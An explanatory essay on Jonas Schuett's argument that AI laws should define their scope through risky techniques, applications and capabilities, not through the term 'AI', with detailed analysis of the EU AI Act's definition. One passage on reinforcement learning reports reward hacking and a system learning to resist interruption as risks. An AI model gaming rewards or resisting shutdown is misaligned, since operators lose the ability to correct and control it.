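# Jonas Schuett's case for defining the scope of AI law by risk

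## What the scope of a law is, and what its definitions must achieve

A law's scope is the set of cases it applies to. Legislators have found the scope of laws on artificial intelligence (AI) unusually hard to write, because neither researchers nor lawyers agree on what the term covers. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, first posted in 2019 and published in a journal in 2023, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues that lawmakers should avoid this problem by leaving the term "AI" out of the scope and starting from the risks they want to reduce.

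Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which patients to call in first. The program adds up points for age, symptoms and earlier admissions, and a doctor set the points by hand. When a law on AI comes into force, the hospital's lawyers have to settle whether it applies to the program before they look at any of the duties in the law. In the European Union (EU), much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, does not apply to a tool that is not an "AI system". According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a company that breaks the Act's prohibitions risks a fine of up to 7% of its annual worldwide turnover.

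### Scope clauses and definitions

A law's scope has four dimensions. Material scope is which things or activities the law applies to, personal scope is which people or organisations it binds, territorial scope is where it applies, and temporal scope is when. The AI Act applies to AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It mainly binds "providers", who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and "deployers", who use one professionally. A provider in California comes under the Act if it sells into the EU. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and other parts follow in stages.

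In the 2019 version of his paper, Schuett divides the material scope of a law into an object and an activity. A legislator who has decided which software to regulate must still decide whether the law covers developing, deploying or using it. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes distinctions of this kind. It excludes research and development on a system before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes from the obligations of deployers. Schuett focuses on defining the object and does not settle which activities a law should cover.

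A scope clause rarely settles much on its own, because its terms need legal definitions, the passages of a law that fix what a term means. In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, the scope clause in Article 2 limits the law to certain processing of personal data, and Article 4 defines "personal data" as any information about an identifiable person. The AI Act has the same structure, with the scope clause in Article 2 and the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1). Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024), a post on a law and economics blog, concluded that this definition largely determines the scope of the whole Act. The post also recalled a worry from the time of the first drafts that the Act would reach virtually all software.

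Schuett deals only with the material scope. In 2019 he listed the other dimensions among the questions he left open. The restriction is sensible, since the word "AI" causes trouble in defining what a law covers, and a legislator can borrow rules on place and time from many other laws. But the personal scope depends on the material scope more than it seems to. A "provider" under the AI Act is someone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, so a company that is unsure whether its product is either of these is also unsure whether it is a provider.

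Schuett argues that laws should not use the term "AI" to set their material scope, because no existing definition of it meets the most important requirements for legal definitions. He thinks lawmakers should instead decide which risks they want to reduce and then define the main sources of those risks, which are certain technical approaches, applications and capabilities.

### How the paper came about

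Schuett wrote the first version at Goethe University Frankfurt and dated it August 2019. He called it *A Legal Definition of AI*, though it recommended against having such a definition. He then rewrote and retitled it. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group that has since become the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), released the new text in August 2021 as Working Paper 4-2021. In December 2022, Schuett wrote in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the term "AI" has no generally accepted definition and referred readers to the article, which was still forthcoming. The journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* published it in 2023 (volume 15, issue 1). The free copy on the preprint server arXiv has the 2021 text.

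In the abstract of the working paper, *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, Schuett proposed a "risk-based definition of AI", but in the later abstract he wrote of a "risk-based approach". The later phrase describes the proposal better, since AI is no longer what he wants lawmakers to define.

Schuett now publishes under the name Jonas Freund. He is a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and heads its Risk Management Team, according to the centre's staff page, GovAI's *Jonas Freund*. LawAI's *Jonas Freund* lists the 2021 paper among his publications. Earlier, he was an adviser on AI at the UK Cabinet Office and an intern at Google DeepMind, according to OECD's *Jonas Schuett*, a profile for an expert group on AI risk.

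### The debate he joined

Lawyers had debated defining AI for some years before 2019. Gary Lea argued for a legal definition in a 2015 article in The Conversation. Jacob Turner, in his book *Robot Rules*, and Martinez, in the *Nevada Law Journal*, also wanted a single definition. Turner defined AI as the ability of a non-natural entity to make choices by an evaluative process. With a single definition, a company could check its product against one text, and courts would be less likely to disagree about what the same word means in different statutes.

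Chris Reed, Miriam Buiten, and Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley thought it unworkable to define AI in law. In *You Might Be a Robot* (2019), Casey and Lemley argued that technologies so varied and quick to change may not have a right definition. They advised regulating behaviour rather than things, or "verbs, not nouns". Where the law must tell robots apart from everything else, they preferred to let courts do it case by case. Schuett shares their doubts about a definition but trusts courts less. In 2019 he warned that courts and authorities should not coin definitions of AI either, because he expected these to be as broad and vague as a legislator's.

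Schuett found that neither side justified its standards for a legal definition. Critics called a definition too broad, too vague or likely to become outdated, without explaining why these were faults. Yet lawyers routinely work with vague terms. Towns ban vehicles from parks, for example, even though it is unclear whether a child's scooter counts as a vehicle. Anyone who rejects "AI" as a legal term therefore has to show which standard it fails and why a legislator has to meet that standard.

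### Six requirements for legal definitions

Schuett lists six requirements for legal definitions. A definition must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it must be precise and understandable. He traces these four requirements to legal principles that bind legislators. A definition should also be practicable and flexible, but he bases these two on good legislative practice, which legislators are not bound to follow. He considered only EU and US law, and he does not claim that the list is exhaustive, which it probably isn't. For instance, none of the six requirements covers what the EU's legislators asked for in recital 12 of the AI Act, a definition that stays close to the work of international organisations so that the laws of different countries converge.

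A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's aim gives no reason to regulate. Weitzelt (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed one hundred legal definitions of AI and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed use wording that would classify a sundial as AI. Schuett bases his objection to over-inclusive definitions on the principle of proportionality in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, under which the EU may do no more than its objectives require. Imposing duties on sundial makers would protect nobody, so no objective requires it. But the principle has less force against definitions than this example suggests, because the burden comes from a law's duties, and a broad definition may do little harm if the duties that build on it are narrow. The principle is also mainly European. Vicki Jackson, whose 2015 article on proportionality Schuett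 cites, noted that many regard the United States as an outlier in this respect.

Under-inclusion is the opposite fault, where a definition leaves out cases that the law's aim gives reason to regulate. The hospital's program may be one such case. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover a program whose points were set by hand. It would be much more likely to cover the program if a computer had worked out the points from old patient records. But a patient whom the program wrongly puts last is just as badly off either way. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, similarly argued that lawmakers should not exempt classical algorithms and statistical techniques from regulatory attention.

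Schuett bases the rule against under-inclusion on the principle of effectiveness, because a law that misses its target cases cannot achieve its aim. Of the four binding requirements, this one seems to have the weakest legal basis, at least in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) that a legislature may address a problem one step at a time, so it may knowingly leave part of the problem alone.

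Whether a definition is over-inclusive or under-inclusive depends on what the law is for. If legislators want to prevent unfair treatment of patients, a definition that leaves out the points table is under-inclusive. If they are worried about machines escaping their operators' control, a definition that includes the table is over-inclusive. Much of Schuett's later argument depends on this, because the term "AI" names a technology without specifying a regulatory aim.

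A definition is precise if it gives a clear answer for a given case. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, applied the main criterion of the AI Act's definition, a system's ability to "infer how to generate outputs", to real-world examples and found it vague and ambiguous. A precise definition is not necessarily understandable to the people who have to follow the law. A law on "policies that result from temporal-difference learning" might be precise to a machine learning specialist but mean nothing to the hospital manager who has to comply with it.

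Schuett bases both requirements on the principle of legal certainty in the EU and the vagueness doctrine in the United States, and he cites one case for each. In 2005 security staff at Vienna airport made Gottfried Heinrich leave his plane because he had tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. The EU's rules on prohibited articles were in an annex that it had never published. The Court of Justice held in 2009 that the annex could not bind individuals, because legal certainty requires that people can find out exactly what obligations a rule imposes on them. The American case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), concerned an Oklahoma law under which state contractors could be fined or imprisoned for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The law did not specify which rate applied or how far a locality extended. The Supreme Court struck it down because people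 "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

These cases establish the principles, but they differ considerably from a dispute about the word "AI". Heinrich could not read the rule at all. The contractors in *Connally* faced criminal penalties, and the Supreme Court has since tolerated more vagueness in laws with only civil penalties. An American court might well uphold a law that defines AI vaguely if the law imposes, say, a duty to register. Schuett's requirement is still reasonable for legislators, who should aim for a clearer definition than the minimum a court would accept.

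Practicability is how easy a definition is to apply. "Software that most users would mistake for a human being" has a fairly clear meaning, and anyone can understand it, but an authority would have to run an experiment on every product to know whether the law applied. "Software that identifies people by their faces" is far easier to apply, because an inspector can usually tell from a product's documentation whether it does this.

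A flexible definition continues to work as technology changes. If a legislator in the 1980s had defined AI as expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, the law would not cover today's language models. In 2019 Schuett called this requirement "permanence", and he accepted that definitions of particular techniques and uses will become outdated however they are drafted. As a possible remedy, he suggested that parliament could put a broad definition in the statute and let an authority add a narrower one in administrative rules, which the authority can update without new legislation.

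The requirements can also conflict. The Carnegie Endowment noted that definitions comparing machines with humans are imprecise but accommodate new technical developments more easily. A list of techniques is more precise but adapts less easily. Schuett treats precision as binding and flexibility as good practice, but an inflexible list can also breach a binding requirement. A list that is complete when parliament adopts it can have gaps five years later, which makes the law under-inclusive. His scheme therefore favours the list less clearly than the priority he gives precision would suggest.

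## Testing whether "artificial intelligence" can set a law's scope

Schuett collects definitions of AI from computer scientists, legal scholars and governments and checks them against his six requirements. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, defined AI in 2007 as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook, call AI the study of agents that perceive their environment and act. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer defines AI as machines that can perform tasks that would require intelligence if a human performed them. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, chose a definition without the word "intelligence". It covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions,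 recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act was similar, but it added "content" to the outputs and covered only software developed with techniques listed in its Annex I.

McCarthy, Russell and Norvig were describing a field of research, not writing for legislators. Schuett includes them because legislators borrow from academics. For instance, the definition in the US defence authorisation act for 2019 relies heavily on Russell and Norvig's textbook.

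### Schuett's verdicts

Schuett finds the definitions highly over-inclusive. A program that plays computer games is AI under McCarthy's definition because it achieves goals, and under the OECD's because it makes decisions that influence a virtual environment. Schuett sees no need to regulate such a program.

Schuett's case that definitions of AI are under-inclusive is weaker. He borrows Scherer's example of a driverless car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, this car may not count as intelligent, and a law on AI would leave out the car that most needs regulating. But the OECD's definition does not require a system to achieve its goals. A car that misses a pedestrian still makes decisions that influence its surroundings, so the OECD's definition covers it. The EU draft's definition also covers it if the car uses a listed technique.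 Schuett claims only that some definitions are under-inclusive, and he omits the point when he sums up.

Schuett is more convincing on precision. Scherer's definition depends on what human intelligence is, which is disputed. McCarthy avoids the comparison with humans by replacing "intelligence" with "goal", but it is no easier to say whether a machine has a goal. A thermostat that keeps a room at twenty degrees could be described as achieving a goal or as a switch responding to heat. Russell and Norvig write about rational agents, which choose the action with the best expected outcome. No system always does this, and often nobody can work out beforehand which action is best. A court would have to decide how often a system must choose well to count as rational.

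Schuett considers it debatable whether the term "artificial intelligence" is understandable and practicable. Most people think they know what it means, but films may have taught them to imagine something humanlike. An authority may be able to check whether a system achieves its goals, but courts could not run a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, in every case.

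The definitions pass only on flexibility, since several are decades old and still fit new systems. Schuett notes that McCarthy's complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more" concerns how people use the word and needn't affect a fixed legal text. Still, the verdict is slightly generous, because the OECD's 2019 list of outputs left out content, which chatbots and image generators produce. The AI Act lists content separately, though one can argue that a chatbot's answer is a series of predictions about the next word, and the OECD's list does include predictions.

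### Could a better definition pass?

Schuett doubts that a satisfactory definition of AI exists, although a survey of existing definitions cannot rule out a better one in the future. He argues that such definitions are inherently over-inclusive and vague because the term "AI" is so broad that it will always include systems whose very different risks require different legal treatment.

The definitions are over-inclusive because the ordinary meaning of "AI" is very broad. A legislator can give a word any meaning and could define "AI" as facial recognition by the police, which would not be over-inclusive in a law on police surveillance. But this definition would mislead readers, and under Schuett's requirement of understandability, legislators should stay close to ordinary usage.

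A term can be broad without being vague. "Software" is broader than "AI" on most accounts, yet people rarely disagree about whether something is software. "AI" is vague because people disagree about what intelligence is. A definition can avoid that dispute by listing techniques, as the EU's draft AI Act did.

A broad definition is also harmless where a law's aim is equally broad. For example, a law requiring every ministry to publish a list of the AI it uses might well need to cover the whole category. Schuett is concerned with laws that reduce particular risks, and he seems to be right that the word "AI" cannot pick out the cases these laws need to regulate. He has not shown that every definition must fail, but his advice to legislators doesn't depend on that.

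### Three objections

Schuett considers the objection that many legal terms are imprecise and courts manage anyway. He replies that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is close to the extreme. He doesn't compare it with other terms, though, and "reasonable" or "good faith" look at least as vague. A better defence might be that those words usually guide people who already know that a law applies to them, whereas a vague scope leaves people unsure whether they have any duties at all. Schuett also replies that a vague statute only passes the problem to the courts, whose case law would have to meet the same six requirements. This is a serious difficulty for companies, which need to know their duties before they launch a product, because a ruling may come years later.

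Casey and Lemley, among others, would leave the definition to judges. Schuett does not argue against this, because he sees it as a matter of legal tradition. Scholars from civil law countries, like him, expect statutes to contain definitions, while common law scholars are used to getting them from judges. His concession is surprising, because if the problem is the term's breadth, a judge who defines it will have the same problem. However, a judge can rule on one system and the harm it did without defining anything else.

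The third objection is that the EU's draft applied to "AI systems" and contained a single definition of them. Schuett answers that the term was an "empty shell", which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had presumably kept for communication. The substance was in two annexes, Annex I listing techniques and Annex III listing high-risk uses. The main duties applied to systems that used a listed technique for a listed purpose, which is close to what Schuett recommends. He thinks the rest of the definition, about outputs that influence an environment, played no meaningful role.

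Critics of the draft read it similarly. *More Than Meets the AI* (2021), a report by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, calls the criterion about outputs "almost meaningless", which leaves the list of techniques to decide what counts as AI. The think tank objected that this list was far too wide. Besides machine learning, it included logic- and knowledge-based approaches, statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. So the draft may have avoided the vagueness of the term "AI" but kept much of its over-inclusiveness.

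Schuett adds that the Commission explained at length why its approach was proportionate, future-proof and good for legal certainty. He thinks this suggests that it saw problems with the alternatives. The explanation is weak evidence of that, since the Commission has to justify the proportionality of every law it proposes.

### The definition the EU enacted

The EU dropped the list of techniques before it adopted the Act in 2024. Annex I now lists product safety laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices. Article 3(1) defines an "AI system" by seven elements, and the European Commission explains each one in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

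| Element of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers | Things that do not compute |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Produces some output that nobody controls by hand | Fully manual tools |
| May exhibit adaptiveness | May go on learning in use, but need not | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that developers coded, or that one can deduce from its behaviour | Almost nothing |
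| Infers how to generate outputs | Developers built it with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based techniques | Software that only executes rules written by people, and "basic data processing" |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Produces one of these four kinds of output | Very little |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, data flows or other software | Passive systems |

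The definition's scope depends almost entirely on "infers", because any ordinary program runs on a machine, serves some purpose and produces an output that affects something. Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* describes "varying levels" and "may" as "vagueness on top of vagueness", but these words probably do little harm, because they exclude so little. It is harder to say what inference is. Recital 12 of the Act explains it by naming machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Two of the draft's three groups of techniques therefore remain, but in a recital, which guides interpretation and is not binding by itself.

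The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved its draft guidelines four days later and adopted them formally on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They place four kinds of software outside the definition:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as software that allocates bandwidth on a satellite
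- basic data processing, such as a database filter or a dashboard of past sales
- classical heuristics, meaning hand-written rules of thumb for finding approximate solutions
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's

The European Commission's guidelines class a chess program that searches through moves and rates positions by hand-written rules as classical heuristics, so it is not AI. A chess program that learned by playing against itself would be AI, although it is no more dangerous. The Commission also counts "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, which is hard to reconcile with excluding the first program. It gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Truth on the Market warned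 in 2024 that expert systems, search algorithms and decision trees might come under the Act by accident, and the guidelines have not removed that worry.

### A borderline case: the credit score

Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted". A computer uses logistic regression, a statistical method that is decades old, to find the weights that best fit these records. The result might be:

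z = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.5 × (years in current job)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an applicant with three missed payments and one year in her job, z is −0.1 and the probability of default is 47.5%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%, so she doesn't get the loan.

This looks like an AI system under the wording of Article 3(1), because the computer derived a model from data and the model turns an applicant's details into a prediction that affects her. The Commission itself describes learning from labelled examples as machine learning and mentions fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also argues, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), that logistic regression is within the definition.

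Yet the European Commission names "linear or logistic regression methods" in its paragraph on mathematical optimisation. It explains that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats long-established use as a sign of this. The wording could exclude regression itself or only software that makes regression faster. The bank's score is meant to predict what a person will do, and it doesn't speed up any calculation. The paragraphs on simple prediction may fit the score better, but their examples are mostly plain averages.

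The financial industry had campaigned for an exclusion. In the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), industry bodies asked lawmakers to protect credit scoring and explained that most scores rest on traditional statistics such as logistic regression. The day before the Commission approved the draft guidelines, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025) that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed them. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, says in *Artificial intelligence* that it helped to bring about a narrower reading. It argues that such statistical models are deterministic, easy to interpret and fixed once in use. But Article 3(1) doesn't mention interpretability, and it makes adaptiveness optional.

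The line is also hard to defend technically. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that the guidelines don't count a simple statistical model as AI but do count a neural network doing nearly the same computation. Removing the intermediate layers from a typical neural network that predicts defaults leaves a logistic regression.

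Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the Act, so from December 2027 the bank will have extensive duties if its score is an AI system. If it isn't, the Act doesn't apply to the score. Data Protection Report noted that an exclusion would free many systems from the high-risk duties, but warned that authorities and courts might not follow the guidelines.

Schuett might accept some difference in treatment. He criticised the 2021 draft for treating all listed techniques alike and argued that a recruiting system based on simple statistics would pose less risk than one based on supervised learning. But this distinction wouldn't settle the case, because he defines supervised learning as learning a function from labelled pairs of inputs and outputs, which is what the bank's computer does.

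### Is "AI system" still an empty shell?

The EU amended the Act through a regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain new definitions of small and mid-sized companies and a narrower definition of "safety component". They mention no change to the definition of "AI system", so the 2024 wording appears to stand.

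The term "safety component" helps determine which AI systems in regulated products are high-risk. Legislators changed its definition because they found the old one unclear and feared that it would make the high-risk class broader than the risks justified. These are Schuett's objections about precision and over-inclusion, applied to a term within the Act. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify.

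Schuett's description of the draft is still partly true of the Act. The European Commission writes that the Act will impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems, because most duties depend on what a system is used for.

One duty, however, applied to every provider and deployer of an AI system, whatever the system was for: they had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". In 2026 the European Parliament and Council concluded that a strict obligation did not suit all of them and burdened small companies in particular. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy instead. This gives Schuett's case some support, because the duty's scope depended on the term "AI" alone and proved too broad.

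But the term "AI system" now helps decide what the Act covers. In the draft, a list decided which techniques counted, and the term was little more than a name for the result. The definition now depends on the word "infers", and software that fails this test is outside the Act even if it is used to refuse loans. The industry's fight over logistic regression suggests that the definition has practical effects. Schuett's reply to the third objection is therefore weaker as an account of EU law than it was in 2021. His argument against the term has gained support, however, because the EU now relies on a general definition that is imprecise in a case affecting millions of borrowers.

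### The case for a general definition

Slobodan Tomić and Vid Štimac, who study regulation, still see a use for such a definition. In *Pinning Down an Octopus* (2025), they argue that Article 3(1) establishes jurisdiction by marking off a field in which regulators may act and helping to assign it to particular authorities. Schuett says little about this function. An authority may need to ask questions about a system before anyone knows how risky it is, and a law limited to known risks might not give it the power to do so.

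They don't think the definition is enough to regulate by, and like Schuett they worry that it is too broad. They propose adding an operational definition based on features that do not change, just as one would identify an octopus by its three hearts and eight limbs rather than its colour. They divide every AI system into a decision model, data and an interface, and name three issues for regulators to examine in each. They drew on five interviews and more than twenty policy papers and reports, so the framework is based more on informed judgement than on tests of what works.

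The bank's score fits the framework easily. Tomić and Štimac mention both logistic regression and neural networks as possible parts of a decision model, and the bank's 20% limit is a decision rule in their terms. A regulator would check the model and the rule, along with the old loan records. But the framework doesn't settle the disputed boundary of AI, because a spreadsheet also has data and an interface. It identifies what regulators should examine once a system is within their jurisdiction.

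Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin who advised on the Act, would make the law's scope so wide that few people could dispute its boundary. In *From Definition to Regulation*, a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, Bryson (2025) recalls arguing with a German official who insisted that machine learning differs from ordinary computer science. She agreed but thought the difference irrelevant. She argues that someone who is refused a loan should get enough of an explanation to check that the lender respected her rights, even if the lender's system consists of "clockwork and hamsters". Bryson cares about the effect a system may have, and thinks a company with a simple system should find it easy to defend itself in court. She fears that a narrower scope would lead companies to try to avoid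 the label "AI" and so bring unsafe software into important decisions.

Bryson answers the charge of over-inclusion partly by arguing that compliance is cheap. An American think tank had put the cost at about two million euros per company per year. Her co-author Meeri Haataja, who has run software companies, calculated between 80,000 and 200,000 euros, depending on the company. That is still a lot for a small firm whose software harms nobody, so a broad definition needs a second test to spare such firms. In the AI Act, the list of high-risk uses makes up most of that test.

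On the bank's score, Bryson's argument is stronger than the Commission's, since the reasons for protecting the applicant do not depend on how the lender calculated the applicant's risk. Bryson's position is also closer to Schuett's than it first appears. If "AI" covers clockwork, the term barely distinguishes one system from another, and legislators must decide by other means which systems to regulate. Bryson and Schuett would both consider the harm a system can do. They disagree about whether the law should also consider how someone built it. Bryson thinks this hardly matters, while Schuett thinks some risks come from particular techniques.

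## Writing a scope from techniques, applications and capabilities

The procedure Schuett proposed in 2019 would avoid the dispute over whether the bank's credit score is AI. A legislator first chooses the risk to reduce, here that lenders refuse people unfairly, then identifies the property of the system that causes the risk, and finally defines that property precisely. The property here is presumably that lenders use the system to decide who gets a loan, so the law could apply to "software that estimates whether a person will repay a loan". The bank's formula clearly fits this definition, whether or not logistic regression "infers" anything.

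The second step is the hardest, and Schuett offers little guidance on it. Harms usually have several causes. When the police arrest the wrong man because a facial recognition system matched his face to a photo, the system may have been trained on too few faces like his, or the officers may have trusted the match without checking it. A legislator will define a technique if they blame the training, or a use if they blame the officers. Choosing the property therefore partly means deciding who should have to prevent the harm.

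### Three kinds of property

Schuett sorts a system's properties into technical approaches (how developers make it), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do).

Schuett's first example of a technical approach is reinforcement learning, which he defines as "learning a policy from reward signals that maximizes a value function". A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow in the long run. One risk is reward hacking, where a system earns rewards in a way its designers did not intend. A cleaning robot that gets a point for every piece of rubbish it picks up might learn to tip out the bin and start again. Another risk is that the system may learn to resist interruption, because it earns no reward while it is switched off. He also says that supervised and unsupervised learning can reproduce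 biases in the training data, and that artificial neural networks are hard to interpret, which makes it difficult to decide who is liable for the damage they do.

One of Schuett's applications is facial recognition, which he defines as "the automated identification of a person from a digital image or video". Its risks are racial and gender bias and the loss of privacy. San Francisco banned its own staff from buying or using the technology in 2019. The definition is short and clear, but it seems too wide for a law against surveillance because Schuett counts unlocking a phone as facial recognition. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, is narrower on this point. It includes remote biometric identification but not systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

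For capabilities, Schuett borrows a definition of automated decision-making from guidance on EU data protection law: "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement". It is meant for risks that come from a loss of control, and it excludes systems that only make suggestions to a person who then decides. This could be a serious gap. If a bank employee has to click "confirm" under every score, the system no longer decides without human involvement, yet the applicant may be no better off. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI avoid this problem. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the draft, because it does not change the system's purpose.

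### The scores

In 2019 Schuett judged each kind of property, and the term "AI", against the requirements for legal definitions. He treated over-inclusion and under-inclusion as a single requirement at the time. These were his verdicts:

| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither over- nor under-inclusive | No | Mostly not | Usually | No |
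| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Debatable | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The later version of the paper has six requirements because it treats over-inclusion and under-inclusion separately. Technical approaches clearly meet three of the six, applications four, capabilities four and the term "AI" only one. Technical approaches, applications and capabilities all fail to avoid under-inclusion, because a legislator cannot list uses that nobody has thought of yet, and a developer can often cause the same harm with a different technique.

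Schuett calls these ratings subjective, and their totals are less conclusive than they look. Applications and capabilities tie at four, but in 2019 applications did better on inclusiveness, which he considers legally binding, while capabilities did better on flexibility, which is only good practice, so by his own standards applications should rank first. The totals also ignore how badly a definition fails, so one that misses a single harmful system is rated the same as one that misses half of them.

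Capabilities come out ahead of the term "AI" however the requirements in the table are weighted, because they do at least as well on every requirement and better on three. Someone who rejects this result has to dispute the individual ratings. But a capability cannot define a scope by itself, because a law must specify what has the capability, and many harmless things share it. A vending machine, for example, can act on its physical surroundings, like an industrial robot.

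### Combining properties

Schuett therefore recommends a multi-element scope, which applies only where several properties occur together. In the later version, his example is a law on facial recognition systems that are based on supervised learning and that the police or other authorities use for law enforcement. This scope excludes a phone that recognises its owner and a police program that sorts emails. In 2019 he advised using two to four elements, because a scope with more than four quickly becomes impracticable. He would accept a single element only in a law about one specific use, such as self-driving cars.

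However, every added element has a drawback. In a hypothetical example, a register lists 100 AI systems in one city, and 20 of them could lead to an arrest based on a mistaken identification. Parliament wants to prevent such arrests.

| Scope of the law | Systems covered | Wrongly covered | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Facial recognition for law enforcement | 24 | 5 | 1 |
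| Facial recognition for law enforcement, based on supervised learning | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Defining the scope by application alone works well. It wrongly covers five harmless systems, such as one that only helps the police name unidentified bodies, and misses one that identifies suspects by how they walk. Adding the technique to the definition excludes four of those harmless systems, but it also excludes four harmful ones that learned to compare faces using a different technique.

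Both of the narrower scopes produce six mistakes, so the choice between them depends on which mistakes are worse. Let *w* be the harm done by regulating a harmless system and *m* the harm done by missing a harmful one. The total harm is then 5*w* + *m* for the application alone and *w* + 5*m* for the application with the technique. The second total is smaller only if *w* is greater than *m*, but few legislators would think that needless paperwork for one system is worse than leaving a system that causes wrongful arrests unregulated. The total for the term "AI" is 80*w*, which is less than 5*w* + *m* only if missing one harmful system is more than 75 times as bad as regulating a harmless one.

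Other registers would give different numbers, but adding an element with "and" can only narrow a scope or leave it unchanged. Schuett recommends such elements to reduce over-inclusion, and they do, but they tend to worsen under-inclusion, a fault that all three of his kinds of property already have. An extra element is worth adding if the systems it removes are mostly harmless. Supervised learning is a doubtful choice by that test, because a wrongful arrest is equally bad whatever method the computer used.

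His other suggestion from 2019, that legislators should usually set different scopes for different parts of a law, deals with this better. In his example, the law as a whole applies to software for medical diagnosis, one chapter applies to systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, and a single provision applies to systems that can perform surgery. A diagnostic program with hand-written rules would fall outside the chapter on learning but still have to comply with the rest. Article 10 of the AI Act works in a similar way. Its rules on training data apply only to high-risk systems that developers train with data, while the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems still apply to the others. With nested scopes, a system's technique determines only whether the rules about that technique apply, rather than whether the law applies at all.

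### A test on language models

Schuett wrote his model definitions before chatbots became common, and a current language model is a hard case for them. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This is called self-supervised learning because the right answers come from the text itself. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the model's answers more useful and to make it better at tasks such as programming.

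The first stage doesn't fit clearly into either of two of Schuett's definitions. Supervised learning needs "labeled input-output pairs", and arguably each passage is an input and the next word its label, although nobody attached the labels. Unsupervised learning has to work without explicit feedback, but the model gets feedback on every word. The second stage fits his definition of reinforcement learning fairly well, but so do many game-playing programs. A developer could also avoid that definition by training the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. His definition of a neural network certainly covers the model, but it also covers programs that read handwritten postcodes.

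Applications are a worse fit because a language model has no particular use until someone gives it one. The same model can suggest a diagnosis and rank job applicants. Capabilities fit better, but they depend on what the model is connected to. A model makes decisions in Schuett's sense if it can place orders with a customer's credit card, but not if it only writes text. In 2019 he used almost the same example, contrasting a virtual assistant that reminds its user of a birthday with one that buys products.

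Schuett's categories cover language models, but mostly through techniques, which give little information about what a particular model might do. An application-based law can still reach general-purpose systems if it treats them as intended for every use their provider does not rule out. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take this approach. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and it counts as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An authority can check this fairly easily by reading the provider's documents, but a provider who words all of them carefully can keep the same model outside the high-risk class. Customers are then largely responsible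 for what they do with it. The guidelines are a draft for consultation and will not be binding.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

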